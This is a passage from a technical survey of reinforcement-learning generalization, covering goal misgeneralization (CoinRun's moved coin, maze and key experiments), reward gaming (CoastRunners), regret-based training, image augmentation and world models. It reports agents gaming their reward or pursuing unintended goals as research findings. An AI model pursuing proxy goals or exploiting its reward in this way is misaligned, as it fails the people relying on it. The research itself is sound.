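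*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), distinguishes the two faults by how well an agent scores on the training reward while it misbehaves. An agent that games its specification scores well, while one that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent gamed its specification by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race, and more training would only have made it better at circling.

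### Losing the skill or losing the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in a single agent when conditions change after training. The agent moves through a 3D world and must visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, a partner bot visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles as capably as before and was penalized repeatedly, even though the penalties were visible in its input. Doing nothing would have earned about zero, so the competent failure was worse than getting stuck.

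The diagnosis therefore belongs to an agent together with a particular change, and the same network can get a different one under each test.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. The first is that the path comes from a policy that pursues some reward function, and p_agt(τ) is the path's probability averaged over many possible reward functions. The second is that the path comes from a fixed rule with no goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over many such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

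The researchers tested the definition in a 20 × 20 grid. It gave paths that led reliably to the goal's old location a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route about 7%. The researchers scripted all of these paths, so the test shows that the formula works on clear cases. They concede that it is usually intractable for a network that plays from pixels. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never formally define "low reward".

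For goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They call a model capable of a task if it can learn it quickly there compared with learning from scratch. By this standard, the Breakout agent that failed when Gamrian and Goldberg added a few decorations to the screen had lost its capability, since retraining it took as long as starting over. Yet the same agent played well once a second network had redrawn the screen in the original style. This suggests that the definition, which Shah and colleagues call provisional, can miss skills an agent still has.

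### The moved coin

In the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far right and earns 10 points. They then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened with every random seed the researchers describe.

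Langosco and colleagues plot how often their agents ran past the coin but don't print the figures. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication with the same amount of training, reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a character running right bumps into many coins on the way. The replication attributes the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that can't see the coin would, so their agents may be weakly drawn to it.

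Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels helped further. One reader of an early version estimated from the graph that 2% had cut failures by about two-thirds. These levels give the agent only a tiny incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it 55% of the time, it loses about 4.5 points on each level where the coin was moved. That averages to 0.09 points over all levels, less than 1% of the available reward.

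Training on more ordinary levels would not have had this effect, but it does reduce observational overfitting. "Run right" also doesn't depend on any irrelevant pixels. It is a poor rule for reaching the coin, but the agent would still follow it with a new background, a new layout or a hidden timer.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned to go right or to head for the wall at the end of the level by letting the character walk through that wall. The agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 cases. The critic's value estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

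An early account of the work also examined the CoinRun network whose features researchers had labeled in 2020. On levels with a moved coin, the coin mostly stopped raising that network's value estimate. Jacob Hilton, an author of the 2020 study, pointed out that a second visual change confounded this result. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, which shows two speed squares in the corner, but the test levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks them. Hilton also noted that the later researchers had used the moved-coin levels both to select features and to measure their effect, and suggested selecting features on the unmodified game instead.

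His objection weakens the claim about what that network's features do, but it doesn't affect the main result, because Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on the Procgen version. The 2020 network also still ran competently to the end and ignored the coin without the squares. The published paper doesn't discuss the objection and instead analyzes the critic of the researchers' own agents.

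### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The agents learned to go to that corner rather than to the cheese, and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. As the region grew, agents performed better on mazes with the cheese placed at random, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

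In the second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agents could not rely on its location. In the test, they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. This is only arguably a failure, since nothing in training indicated whether color or shape defined the target. Color is also a visual feature that accompanied reward, so the same result could also be an example of a spurious cue.

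The last experiment rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it got distracted by the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. This behavior involves both goal misgeneralization, because the agent has a goal that the designer didn't intend, and observational overfitting, because it mistakes a status display for part of the world.

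### Two disputed cases

In Pong, most agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested went from winning to losing badly when the opponent stood still after its shot. The reward was correct and the agents failed after the opponent's behavior changed, so this is not specification gaming. It is harder to say whether the agents stayed competent, as goal misgeneralization requires.

"Shortcut" is a reasonable term here. The agent may still be trying to return the ball but misjudge where it is, because it estimates the ball's height partly from the opponent's paddle. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It says goal misgeneralization involves a shortcut *reward function*, which gives the agent a different goal, whereas ordinary shortcut learning involves a shortcut policy.

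Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior. They don't require a network to represent a goal internally, only to perform some non-trivial task nearly perfectly in the new setting, and "keep level with the opponent" might be such a task. But behavior may not show whether the agent has a mistaken aim or a mistaken belief. If the paddle moves to a weighted average of the ball's height and the opponent's, both descriptions of the weight on the opponent's height predict the same next move.

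Other behavior might show whether a Pong agent has learned a shortcut or the wrong goal. Some strong agents aim their shots where the opponent can't reach. If an agent still does this when it manages to hit the ball against a motionless opponent, it is still playing to win, and "shortcut" is the better name. If it stops aiming this way, goal misgeneralization becomes more plausible. Nobody seems to have run this test.

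Kangaroo is different because the reward itself may be at fault. The game gives points for punching monkeys as well as for the rescue. Delfosse and colleagues say that their agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue, and they call this a misalignment between the agents' goals and human ones. If the designer wanted a rescue, the fault resembles the one in CoastRunners, where the game also rewarded something other than its intended goal. If the designer wanted a high score, the agent did well in the original game and the missed rescue doesn't matter.

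But unlike the CoastRunners agent, this agent did badly even by the written reward after the monkeys disappeared, since fruit and the baby still earned points in that version. Its collapse fits goal misgeneralization if it was still seeking monkeys to punch, and a loss of competence if it was stuck. We can't tell which happened from its score of zero, though we might from a recording of its movements.

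Delfosse and colleagues call any policy "misaligned" if it picks the right actions for the wrong reasons. Their best argument for this broad label is that people who rely on an agent care whether it will do the intended thing tomorrow, and in both Pong and Kangaroo a high score hides the risk that it won't. But the label covers problems that need different fixes. Changing Pong's reward would do nothing for an agent that follows the opponent, and more varied levels would do little for an agent that punches because punching earns points.

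*JAXtari* (Delfosse et al.) lets researchers change what the game rewards, so they can test the reward explanation directly. One of its examples is a penalty for punching. Researchers could train one Kangaroo agent with the usual score and another with points only for reaching the baby. If the second agent climbs and the first doesn't, the usual score was the problem. If neither climbs, the rescue may be too hard to find by trial and error.

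### Training against the wrong goal

The success of moving the coin in 2% of levels suggests including training levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain when this works. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are of this kind. A policy that perfectly pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training may still produce that policy.

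Their remedy is to train on the levels with the highest regret, where

regret = best possible return on the level − the agent's return on it.

An agent that ignores the goal has regret near zero on most levels and up to 1 on the few where ignoring it matters, so an adversary that searches for high regret would pick those few. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels. The basic proof assumes the policy can identify which level it is on.

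They tested this in small grid mazes modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues. The agent received a 15 × 15 grid of yes-or-no values, so there was no scenery to overfit. With ordinary random sampling of levels, agents in two of the three tasks kept pursuing the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals differed in about 10% of levels. In the third task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% from the CoinRun result is therefore not a general rule.

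Methods based on regret did better in most cases. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were separating levels. The most advanced, ACCEL, keeps a store of high-regret levels and randomly edits them to make more. It remained robust at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000, but only when a separate program solved each level to calculate the best possible return. Such a program is rarely available for a complicated game. When ACCEL had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than random sampling on the keys-and-chests task. If the agent has never opened all the chests, that estimate is too low.

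The approach also requires that the simulator contain levels that separate the goals, or that the edits can create them, and that the reward be correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge both conditions. If the reward is wrong on the rare levels that the adversary seeks out, extra practice there would teach the agent to game the reward.

Training on a correct goal may also fail to erase an old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and color in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. In tests, they placed two objects in each maze, using 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one the agent reached first over 100 episodes. Agents were often still drawn to features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object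 lacked them. If a feature appeared in both stages, the agent learned less about the new object's other feature. This suggests mixing in corrective levels from the start instead of adding them at the end, though Brown and Young didn't test that schedule against goal misgeneralization.

The same experiment gives some reason to describe the agents as having goals. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and predicted choices from the difference in scores. The scores correctly predicted the favored object in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit them, against 50% for guessing. An agent whose skills had broken down would not choose so consistently.

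A consistent preference could still reflect either an agent's goals or its vision. These agents tended to follow shape more than color, and crosses attracted them most, perhaps because a convolutional network detects crosses most easily. Langosco and colleagues' agents had instead followed color, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. The choice probably depends on the particular shapes, colors and network, since no general preference for color or shape explains both results.

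### An experiment that separates the diagnoses

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general terms that training on data that fit two goals equally well may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one on new data. Since this outcome is possible but not certain, experiments are needed to tell whether it has occurred in a particular agent, starting with the agent's score on the written reward. If the score is high but the behavior is bad, the reward needs correcting, and retraining with a corrected reward should confirm this.

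If the score falls only after a change, the researchers should build levels in which the suspected cue and the intended goal point to different places, and vary the starting position and layout. A navigation agent that keeps reaching the cue from new starting points has kept its skill and misgeneralized its goal. An agent that wanders, dies or replays old moves has lost the skill. The researchers should also compare the agent with a policy that can't see the goal, since in CoinRun such a policy would have looked successful more than half the time.

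Changing only the cue would then show how much of the problem is visual. In the chest game, for example, researchers could hide the inventory display, or move it to another corner, without changing the number of keys in the maze. An agent that stops chasing the display but still hoards keys has two separate faults. Hiding the display would fix only the first, and fixing the hoarding would require training levels in which spare keys are worthless.

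## Does image augmentation stop agents from using distractors?

Image augmentation needs only the images the agent sees, whereas moving a coin or stopping an opponent requires control over the game. During training, a program shifts, recolors or otherwise alters the images in ways that should not change the right action, and the agent learns to respond to the altered image as it would to the original. This works well against distractors that resemble the alterations, but much less well against a cue that stays correlated with the right action, such as Sonic's timer.

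Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state the condition for a safe alteration. A transformation f is "optimality invariant" if

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a)

for every state s and action a, where Q is the expected return and ν stands for random details such as how far to shift the image. Nothing in the training data tells the designer whether the condition holds. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) give mirror images as an example that fails, because flipping the screen swaps the rewards for moving left and right.

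### Random shifts

DrQ, the method that Kostrikov and colleagues developed, alters images only when it trains on them:

1. The agent acts on ordinary 84 × 84 images and stores them in a replay buffer.
2. When training draws an image from the buffer, the program adds 4 pixels to each side by copying the pixels at the edge, which gives a 92 × 92 image.
3. The program cuts out a random 84 × 84 window, so the picture moves by up to 4 pixels in each direction.

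There are 81 possible positions (9 × 9), and the program picks a new one each time it draws the image. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar method, RAD. It applies the same alteration to all the stacked frames of one observation, so the agent can still see how things move.

DrQ also averages over several shifts. The critic's target becomes

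y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σₖ Q(f(s′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ),

where s′ is the next observation and each a′ₖ is the policy's action for one shifted copy of it. The critic's error is then averaged over M shifted copies of the current observation. Kostrikov and colleagues used K = M = 2 for their control tasks. With K = M = 1, DrQ is nearly identical to RAD.

Augmentation made learning much faster. Both groups started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a critic on a replay buffer and a policy to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. Laskin and colleagues report that on Walker Walk, a DeepMind Control Suite task, SAC trained on images scored 42 after 500,000 steps. RAD scored 918, close to the 948 of an agent that received the body's joint positions and speeds directly.

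Kostrikov and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to overfitting. They tested encoders with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters and found that the larger ones did worse without shifts, but all of them scored about the same with shifts. Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects of random cropping separately and found that the benefit came from moving the picture, while hiding the border did little. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) reports that this kind of augmentation had become an essential part of several algorithms that learn from images.

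But a shift moves the robot, the floor and the background together, so the encoder never sees a different background. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) measured how this affects scores on Walker Walk. DrQ scored 892 in training, 520 when the colors changed strongly, and 104 when video replaced both the background and the floor. RAD scored 56 with the same video replacement.

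Laskin and colleagues claim, based on attention maps, that random cropping lets the agent focus on the robot's body and ignore irrelevant details of the scene. Those maps plot where the encoder's last convolutional layer is most active on familiar images, so they can't show how the layer responds to a scene it has never processed.

### Recoloring and blending

Two stronger augmentations more closely resemble the visual changes in the tests. Random convolution passes the image through one randomly initialized network layer, which changes colors and textures but keeps shapes in place. Random overlay blends the frame with an unrelated picture, usually in equal parts.

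Laskin and colleagues found that the best augmentation depends on what changes at test time. They trained CoinRun agents on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes, then tested them on levels with the other half. Recoloring helped more than cropping. Cropping helped more in BigFish, a Procgen game, where agents trained on 200 levels and were tested on ordinary new levels. PPO scored 4.3 without augmentation, 6.7 with cropping, and 1.2 with random convolution, which recolors the image. Ko and Ok found a similar difference between changes in color and changes in layout.

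Strong augmentation can also disrupt learning on the original task. When Hansen and colleagues added random convolution to DrQ, its training score on Walker Walk fell from 892 to 560.

### Why strong augmentation destabilizes Q-learning

The critic's training target includes its own estimate of the next state's value, so randomly altering the next image adds random error to the target. Suppose a critic assigns a value of 80 to a clean image and values from 60 to 100 to recolored versions of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target can then shift by up to about 20 points in either direction, although the reward for a single step is at most 1. The policy also chooses its next action from the altered image, so it may choose a worse one. The critic learns from these errors, which then affect later targets.

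Hansen and colleagues identify a second cause, which they call over-regularization. A critic that trains only on augmented images must handle widely varied images before it has learned the task. The augmented images dominate its updates and make its value estimates less accurate, even for clean images.

Their method, SVEA, addresses both causes. It computes the target from the clean next image,

y = r + γ · max Q_target(s′, a′),

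where Q_target is a slowly updated copy of the critic and the maximum is over actions a′. It then trains the critic on a clean and an altered copy of the current image, with the same target for both:

loss = ½ · (Q(s, a) − y)² + ½ · (Q(s_aug, a) − y)².

The policy trains only on clean images. It shares the critic's encoder, so it should benefit if the encoder learns to produce the same output for the clean and augmented copies of an image.

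The scores in the table are averages of the published scores on five tasks from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. SODA, an earlier method by Hansen and Wang, uses augmented images only in an auxiliary task for the encoder.

| Method | Strong color changes | Video background | Video background and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ (shifts only) | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA (overlay) | 826 | 810 | 442 |
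| SVEA (random convolution) | 895 | 687 | not reported |
| SVEA (overlay) | 889 | 848 | 468 |

Overlay worked much better than random convolution against video, presumably because a blended picture looks more like a video background than a recolored scene does, but the average still fell by almost half when video also covered the floor. SVEA led SODA only slightly in that column and trailed it on two of the five tasks.

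The published ablations on Walker Walk give a less tidy account of the instability. All four variants below used random convolution.

| Images for the critic | Target | Training | Strong color changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered only | Altered | 560 | 569 |
| Altered only | Clean | 596 | 569 |
| Clean and altered | Altered | 872 | 605 |
| Clean and altered | Clean (SVEA) | 833 | 760 |

Adding clean images restored the training score even when the targets were noisy, while cleaning the targets alone barely helped, so over-regularization seems to be the main cause of poor training on this task. Clean targets may matter more for the test score, but the gap between 760 and 605 is about one standard deviation across five runs. The two entries of 569 also have identical standard deviations, which may be a copying error. Hansen and colleagues found that both changes contributed in their learning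 curves for several tasks.

Augmentation mattered even more for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches instead of sliding filters over it. On Walker Walk, DrQ with a transformer encoder scored 920 in training and 94 after strong color changes. SVEA with the same encoder scored 918 in training and 877 after the color changes.

### Training the policy on altered images

SVEA depends on the encoder giving the same output for clean and altered images. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption fails in two ways. A convolutional encoder can learn to ignore colors, but its output still changes when the image shifts or rotates, so the policy receives features it has never trained on. Even with color changes, the encoder may still pass on some differences. The critic's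 own layers may learn to compensate for them, but the policy doesn't use those layers.

Their method, SADA, keeps SVEA's critic loss and also trains the policy on altered images. If o is a clean image and o′ its altered copy, the policy's loss is

−½ · [Q(o, π(o)) + Q(o, π(o′))],

leaving out SAC's bonus for random behavior. The policy has to act well on both images, but the critic always judges the action from the clean one, where its estimate is more reliable.

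Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents for a million steps on six control tasks with six kinds of strong image augmentation. They then tested the agents under 12 conditions, half geometric (rotations and shifts) and half photometric (colors and videos).

| Method | Geometric | Photometric | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 184 | 322 | 253 |
| DrQ with strong augmentation everywhere | 217 | 246 | 231 |
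| SVEA | 232 | 527 | 380 |
| SADA, altered images for the policy only | 655 | 432 | 543 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 | 674 |

SADA's average score is 77% higher than SVEA's, and most of the gain comes from the geometric tests. The policy-only variant supports the explanation, since it recovered most of the geometric score by training the policy directly on altered images.

Some individual scores are weak despite the overall averages. When video replaced the background and floor, SADA scored 270 on Walker Walk. SVEA scored 377 there in the 2021 experiments, with fewer training steps but with overlay as its only strong augmentation. The two setups differ in other ways, but an agent that trains on every alteration at once may do worse on a particular one than an agent that specializes in it. Strong augmentation can also hurt performance. On Cheetah Run with mild color changes, DrQ scored 341 and SADA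 scored 252.

The test conditions also belong to the same families as the training alterations, so these scores measure robustness to kinds of change the designers anticipated. The scores date from 2024, and researchers have since proposed newer methods, so SADA is a reference point but may not be the current best.

### Policy-gradient agents

PPO has a different problem with altered images. It compares the new policy with the old one that collected the data, using the ratio

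π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

At the start of an update, the old and new policies are the same, so the ratio should be 1. If a program alters the image after the agent has acted, the numerator becomes π_new(a | f(s)), and the ratio can take almost any value. For example, if the agent jumped with probability 0.1 on the clean image and would jump with probability 0.5 on the recolored one, the ratio is 5 before any learning has happened. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, commonly by ignoring further gains once the ratio passes 1.2, so it learns nothing from the jump if the jump went better than expected.

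Raileanu and colleagues avoid this by keeping altered images out of PPO's main objective J_PPO. Their method, DrAC, maximizes

J_PPO − α · (G_π + G_V).

G_π is the KL divergence between the action probabilities for the clean and altered images, which is zero when the probabilities match. G_V is the squared difference between the critic's estimates for the two images, and α sets the weight of both penalties.

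They tested the idea on Procgen with 200 training levels. On new levels, where plain PPO scores 100, the average scores were:

| Method | New levels |
|---|---|
| Altered images fed straight to PPO, best alteration for each game | 131 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 138 |
| DrAC, penalty on the policy only | 127 |
| DrAC, penalty on the critic only | 115 |
| DrAC, alteration chosen at random | 103 |

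The theoretical objection to altering PPO's images is sound, but altering them did only modest harm in practice when the alteration suited the game. The difference between 131 and 138 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 10. The choice of alteration mattered more, since choosing at random lost nearly all of the gain. Penalizing the policy also helped more than penalizing the critic, which fits the SADA result.

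Instead of choosing an augmentation by hand, Raileanu and colleagues let the UCB algorithm pick one based on recent training returns. This version, UCB-DrAC, did as well as the best fixed augmentation. But selecting by training returns is an unpromising way to remove a shortcut, because an augmentation that disrupts a shortcut that increases reward should lower the training return, at least at first, so the algorithm would tend to avoid it.

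### Swapping features and masking pixels

Some methods alter the network's internal features instead of its input. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* adds a layer called CLOP after the encoder's last convolution. During training, this layer visits the positions of the feature map in random order and, with a fixed probability, swaps all the features at each position with those at a neighboring one. Because the features move together, a description of an enemy, for example, stays intact but may shift slightly to the left. During testing, the layer does nothing.

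CLOP relies on the assumption that a good action stays good when objects move slightly. That is reasonable for most of a platform game but less so for a jump that needs exact timing. Bertoin and Rachelson first tested CLOP on handwritten digits, training a network on one collection and testing it on another. Accuracy on the second collection was 91.2% with CLOP, 81.6% with no regularization and 77.7% with dropout. They also report that CLOP generalized better on Procgen than other leading regularization methods.

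CLOP should weaken rules that tie an action to an exact place on the screen, as averaging the feature maps probably does. It should help less when the distractor is a clock, because swapping moves the features that encode the digits but doesn't remove them.

Saliency maps can also guide training directly. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute a gradient-based map of the critic's estimate and keep only the pixels with the highest values. Let M be a mask that is 1 for those pixels and 0 elsewhere. The critic's loss gains the term

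λ · (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²,

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel and λ sets the term's weight. This pushes the critic to give the same estimate when everything outside the mask is black. In a second task, the encoder has to predict the mask from an altered copy of the image, so that it learns which pixels matter whatever the colors.

Bertoin and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, especially on the harder versions. But they acknowledge that it needs reasonably good initial saliency maps. If an agent has already learned to rely on a timer, the timer will probably fall inside the mask, and the extra loss would then train the critic to ignore the pits and enemies outside it. The method strengthens the agent's existing focus, which helps against random video but could also reinforce a spurious cue.

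### Why a clock survives most augmentation

The two-number example explains what an alteration must do to remove a shortcut. Suppose the program multiplies the cue, which otherwise equals the true signal s, by a random number m with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The policy's action is then (w₁ + w₂·m)·s. Since the correct action is k·s, the average squared error is proportional to

(w₁ + w₂·μ − k)² + w₂²·σ².

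If σ is above zero, the error reaches zero only when w₂ = 0 and w₁ = k, which is the correct policy. If σ is zero, any weights with w₁ + w₂·μ = k give zero training error, so the policy can still use the shortcut. An alteration therefore has to change the information in the cue while preserving the information in the signal.

Most augmentations leave a clock readable. After a 4-pixel shift, the digits still show the time. Random convolution recolors them and overlay blends them with a photograph, but if they stay legible, σ is effectively zero. Such training could even make the encoder better at reading the clock, since it has to do so in many different colors. Changing background colors, however, can break a rule such as "a black background means a short level", because the color itself is the cue.

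Cutout, which covers a random patch of the image, sometimes hides the clock. That would be enough in the linear example, but a neural network could learn to follow the clock when it is visible and watch for pits when it isn't.

Covering the clock in every image prevents the agent from using it. Song and colleagues did this in Sonic, with modest gains. But the designer must first suspect that the clock is a distractor and be sure that the task has no real deadline. Random recoloring likewise requires knowing that color doesn't matter to the task. If an agent has to collect yellow gems and avoid red ones of the same shape, recoloring removes the only difference between them.

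A more targeted alteration would replace the digits in each training image with digits from a random moment of another episode. The clock would look normal but carry no information about the current state, so σ would be above zero and the agent would never see an unfamiliar black box. None of the methods above does this, and its benefit wouldn't show up on the control benchmarks, because their distractors never correlate with progress. Comparing this alteration in Sonic with the black rectangle and with ordinary random shifts would show how much of the benefit comes from breaking the correlation.

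## Why do world models that reconstruct pixels learn irrelevant detail?

Some agents learn a world model, a simulator of the game or robot that they can use for practice. A common type of world model learns partly by reconstructing every image it receives. Scenery usually fills most of an image, so this pushes the model to learn about scenery whether or not it affects the task.

### How Dreamer learns its model

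Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, an agent that handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. Its world model has six parts:

- The sequence model updates a memory, h_t, from the previous memory, latent code and action.
- The encoder turns the current image x_t and the memory into a short random code, z_t.
- The dynamics predictor guesses z_t from h_t alone, without the image.
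- The reward predictor estimates the reward r_t.
- The continue predictor estimates c_t, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends.
- The decoder redraws the image from h_t and z_t.

The policy and the critic receive only the latent state, which consists of h_t and z_t. They are trained on imagined sequences of 16 steps, in which the dynamics predictor supplies each new z_t and the decoder produces no images. In *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first Dreamer, the decoder only provides a learning signal.

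The loss for each step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep,

where

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]).

Here q is the encoder's distribution over z_t and p is the dynamics predictor's. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are, and "sg" blocks the gradient through the term in brackets. L_dyn trains only the predictor to match the encoder, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easy to predict. Neither term has any effect when the divergence is below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

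L_rep is the only term that directly discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable detail, and its weight is small. Above the free nat, each further nat of surprise adds only 0.1 to the encoder's loss, so the encoder is trained to store a detail whenever doing so lowers L_pred by more than that. Hafner and colleagues recognized that complex 3D scenes contain details that don't matter for control and call for a stronger penalty, while games with static backgrounds, where a few pixels may decide the outcome, call for a weaker one. The free nat and the small weight let one setting work for both, but they don't help the encoder tell a useful detail from a useless one.

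### A ball against a video

A 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels. A 2 × 2 ball covers about 0.1% of them, while a 3,000-pixel video background covers 73%.

Suppose the image loss is the squared error summed over pixels and their three color values, each between 0 and 1. If the ball is four white pixels on black, leaving it out adds 4 × 3 × 1² = 12 to the loss. If every color value in the 3,000-pixel background video is off by 0.1, the background adds 3,000 × 3 × 0.1² = 90. Cutting that error to 0.09 lowers the background's share to 72.9, a reduction of 17.1. Sharpening the video slightly therefore reduces the loss more than drawing the ball, which is the object the agent has to catch.

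The latent state can't hold both relevant and irrelevant detail in full. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of DreamerV3 in which z_t consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so a new image can add at most 32 × 5 = 160 bits. A background that never changes takes up none of this space, because the decoder can learn it once and draw it every time, but a background that varies takes up space that relevant detail could use.

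### What the models kept and lost

The problem dates back to the start of the current line of work, which *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) traces to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018). They divided an agent into an image model, a memory and a small controller. The image model compressed each frame into a few dozen numbers, and they trained it separately from the rest, on frames from random play. In a Doom scenario, it reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the side walls. In a car racing game, it failed to reproduce road tiles that were relevant to the task. The racing agent still averaged 906 points over 100 races, enough to count as solving the game, so losing a relevant detail does not always prevent an agent from succeeding.

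The loss is more serious when backgrounds move. *MuDreamer* (2024) reports that when driving videos played behind simulated robots, DreamerV3's reconstructions showed the details of the video but left out the robot's body. *Segment to Focus* (2026) found a related fault in a model that infers hidden actions from video. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, the model reproduced the distracting video and the camera shake with pixel accuracy. When the researchers counted only the error inside a mask around the robot, the model drew the robot sharply and everything else as a blurry texture.

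Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in the latent state. In their NoisyShape environment, the agent's actions change an object's shape, size and color. At every step, the object jumps to a random position in front of a random video frame, covering about 1% to 21% of the image. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict the object's properties from the latent state, both when the model received the image and after 15 imagined steps.

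DreamerV3's latent state revealed the object's shape 69% of the time at first and 29% after 15 steps, when guessing would give 25%. It also recorded the object's position precisely, although the position was random and useless for prediction. It kept the color almost perfectly (99.7%), so it had not lost the object altogether. Shape was probably lost most because drawing a circle as a square of the same color gets only the pixels near the edge wrong.

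### Choosing which pixels count

The most direct remedy is to reconstruct only the relevant parts of the image. In *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024), Kim, Lanier and Fox used the true outlines of the task-relevant objects to train the decoder to reconstruct only those objects. Ordinary Dreamer failed on every task with distractions. The masked version achieved returns comparable to Dreamer's without distractions, and did better in Cartpole Swingup, possibly because even the distraction-free version of that task contains small moving dots.

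That result supports the pixel-area explanation, since the dynamics model and the policy learning did not have to change. Like covering Sonic's timer, though, the remedy requires someone to know in advance what matters. When the researchers used a segmentation model to get the outlines from a single example, the model failed on the small objects in Reacher, a task in which an arm must touch a target.

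Other methods try to learn the division. Fu, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), train two latent models side by side, one for the task and one for distractors. Each draws a full image, and a learned mask M blends them:

redrawn image = task image ⊙ M + distractor image ⊙ (1 − M).

The policy receives only the task model's state. The blended loss could be low even if the distractor model learned nothing and the task model reconstructed the whole image, so an extra loss also trains the distractor model to reconstruct the image by itself.

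Denoised MDP (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) divides latent information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to reward. Iso-Dream++ uses controllability alone, with one branch for what the agent's actions change, such as a walking robot's legs, and another for what changes without them, such as passing traffic. It learns this division partly by predicting each action from the states before and after it, a technique called inverse dynamics.

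All of these methods keep the pixel loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict in the shared latent state, because the reconstruction loss rewards keeping everything there while the other losses reward moving some of it elsewhere. The result depends on how carefully the designer balances the losses.

### Grouping situations by reward and dynamics

Bisimulation offers a definition of relevance that doesn't mention pixels. Two situations are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to equivalent situations. A graded version measures the distance between situations s and s′ as

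d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ],

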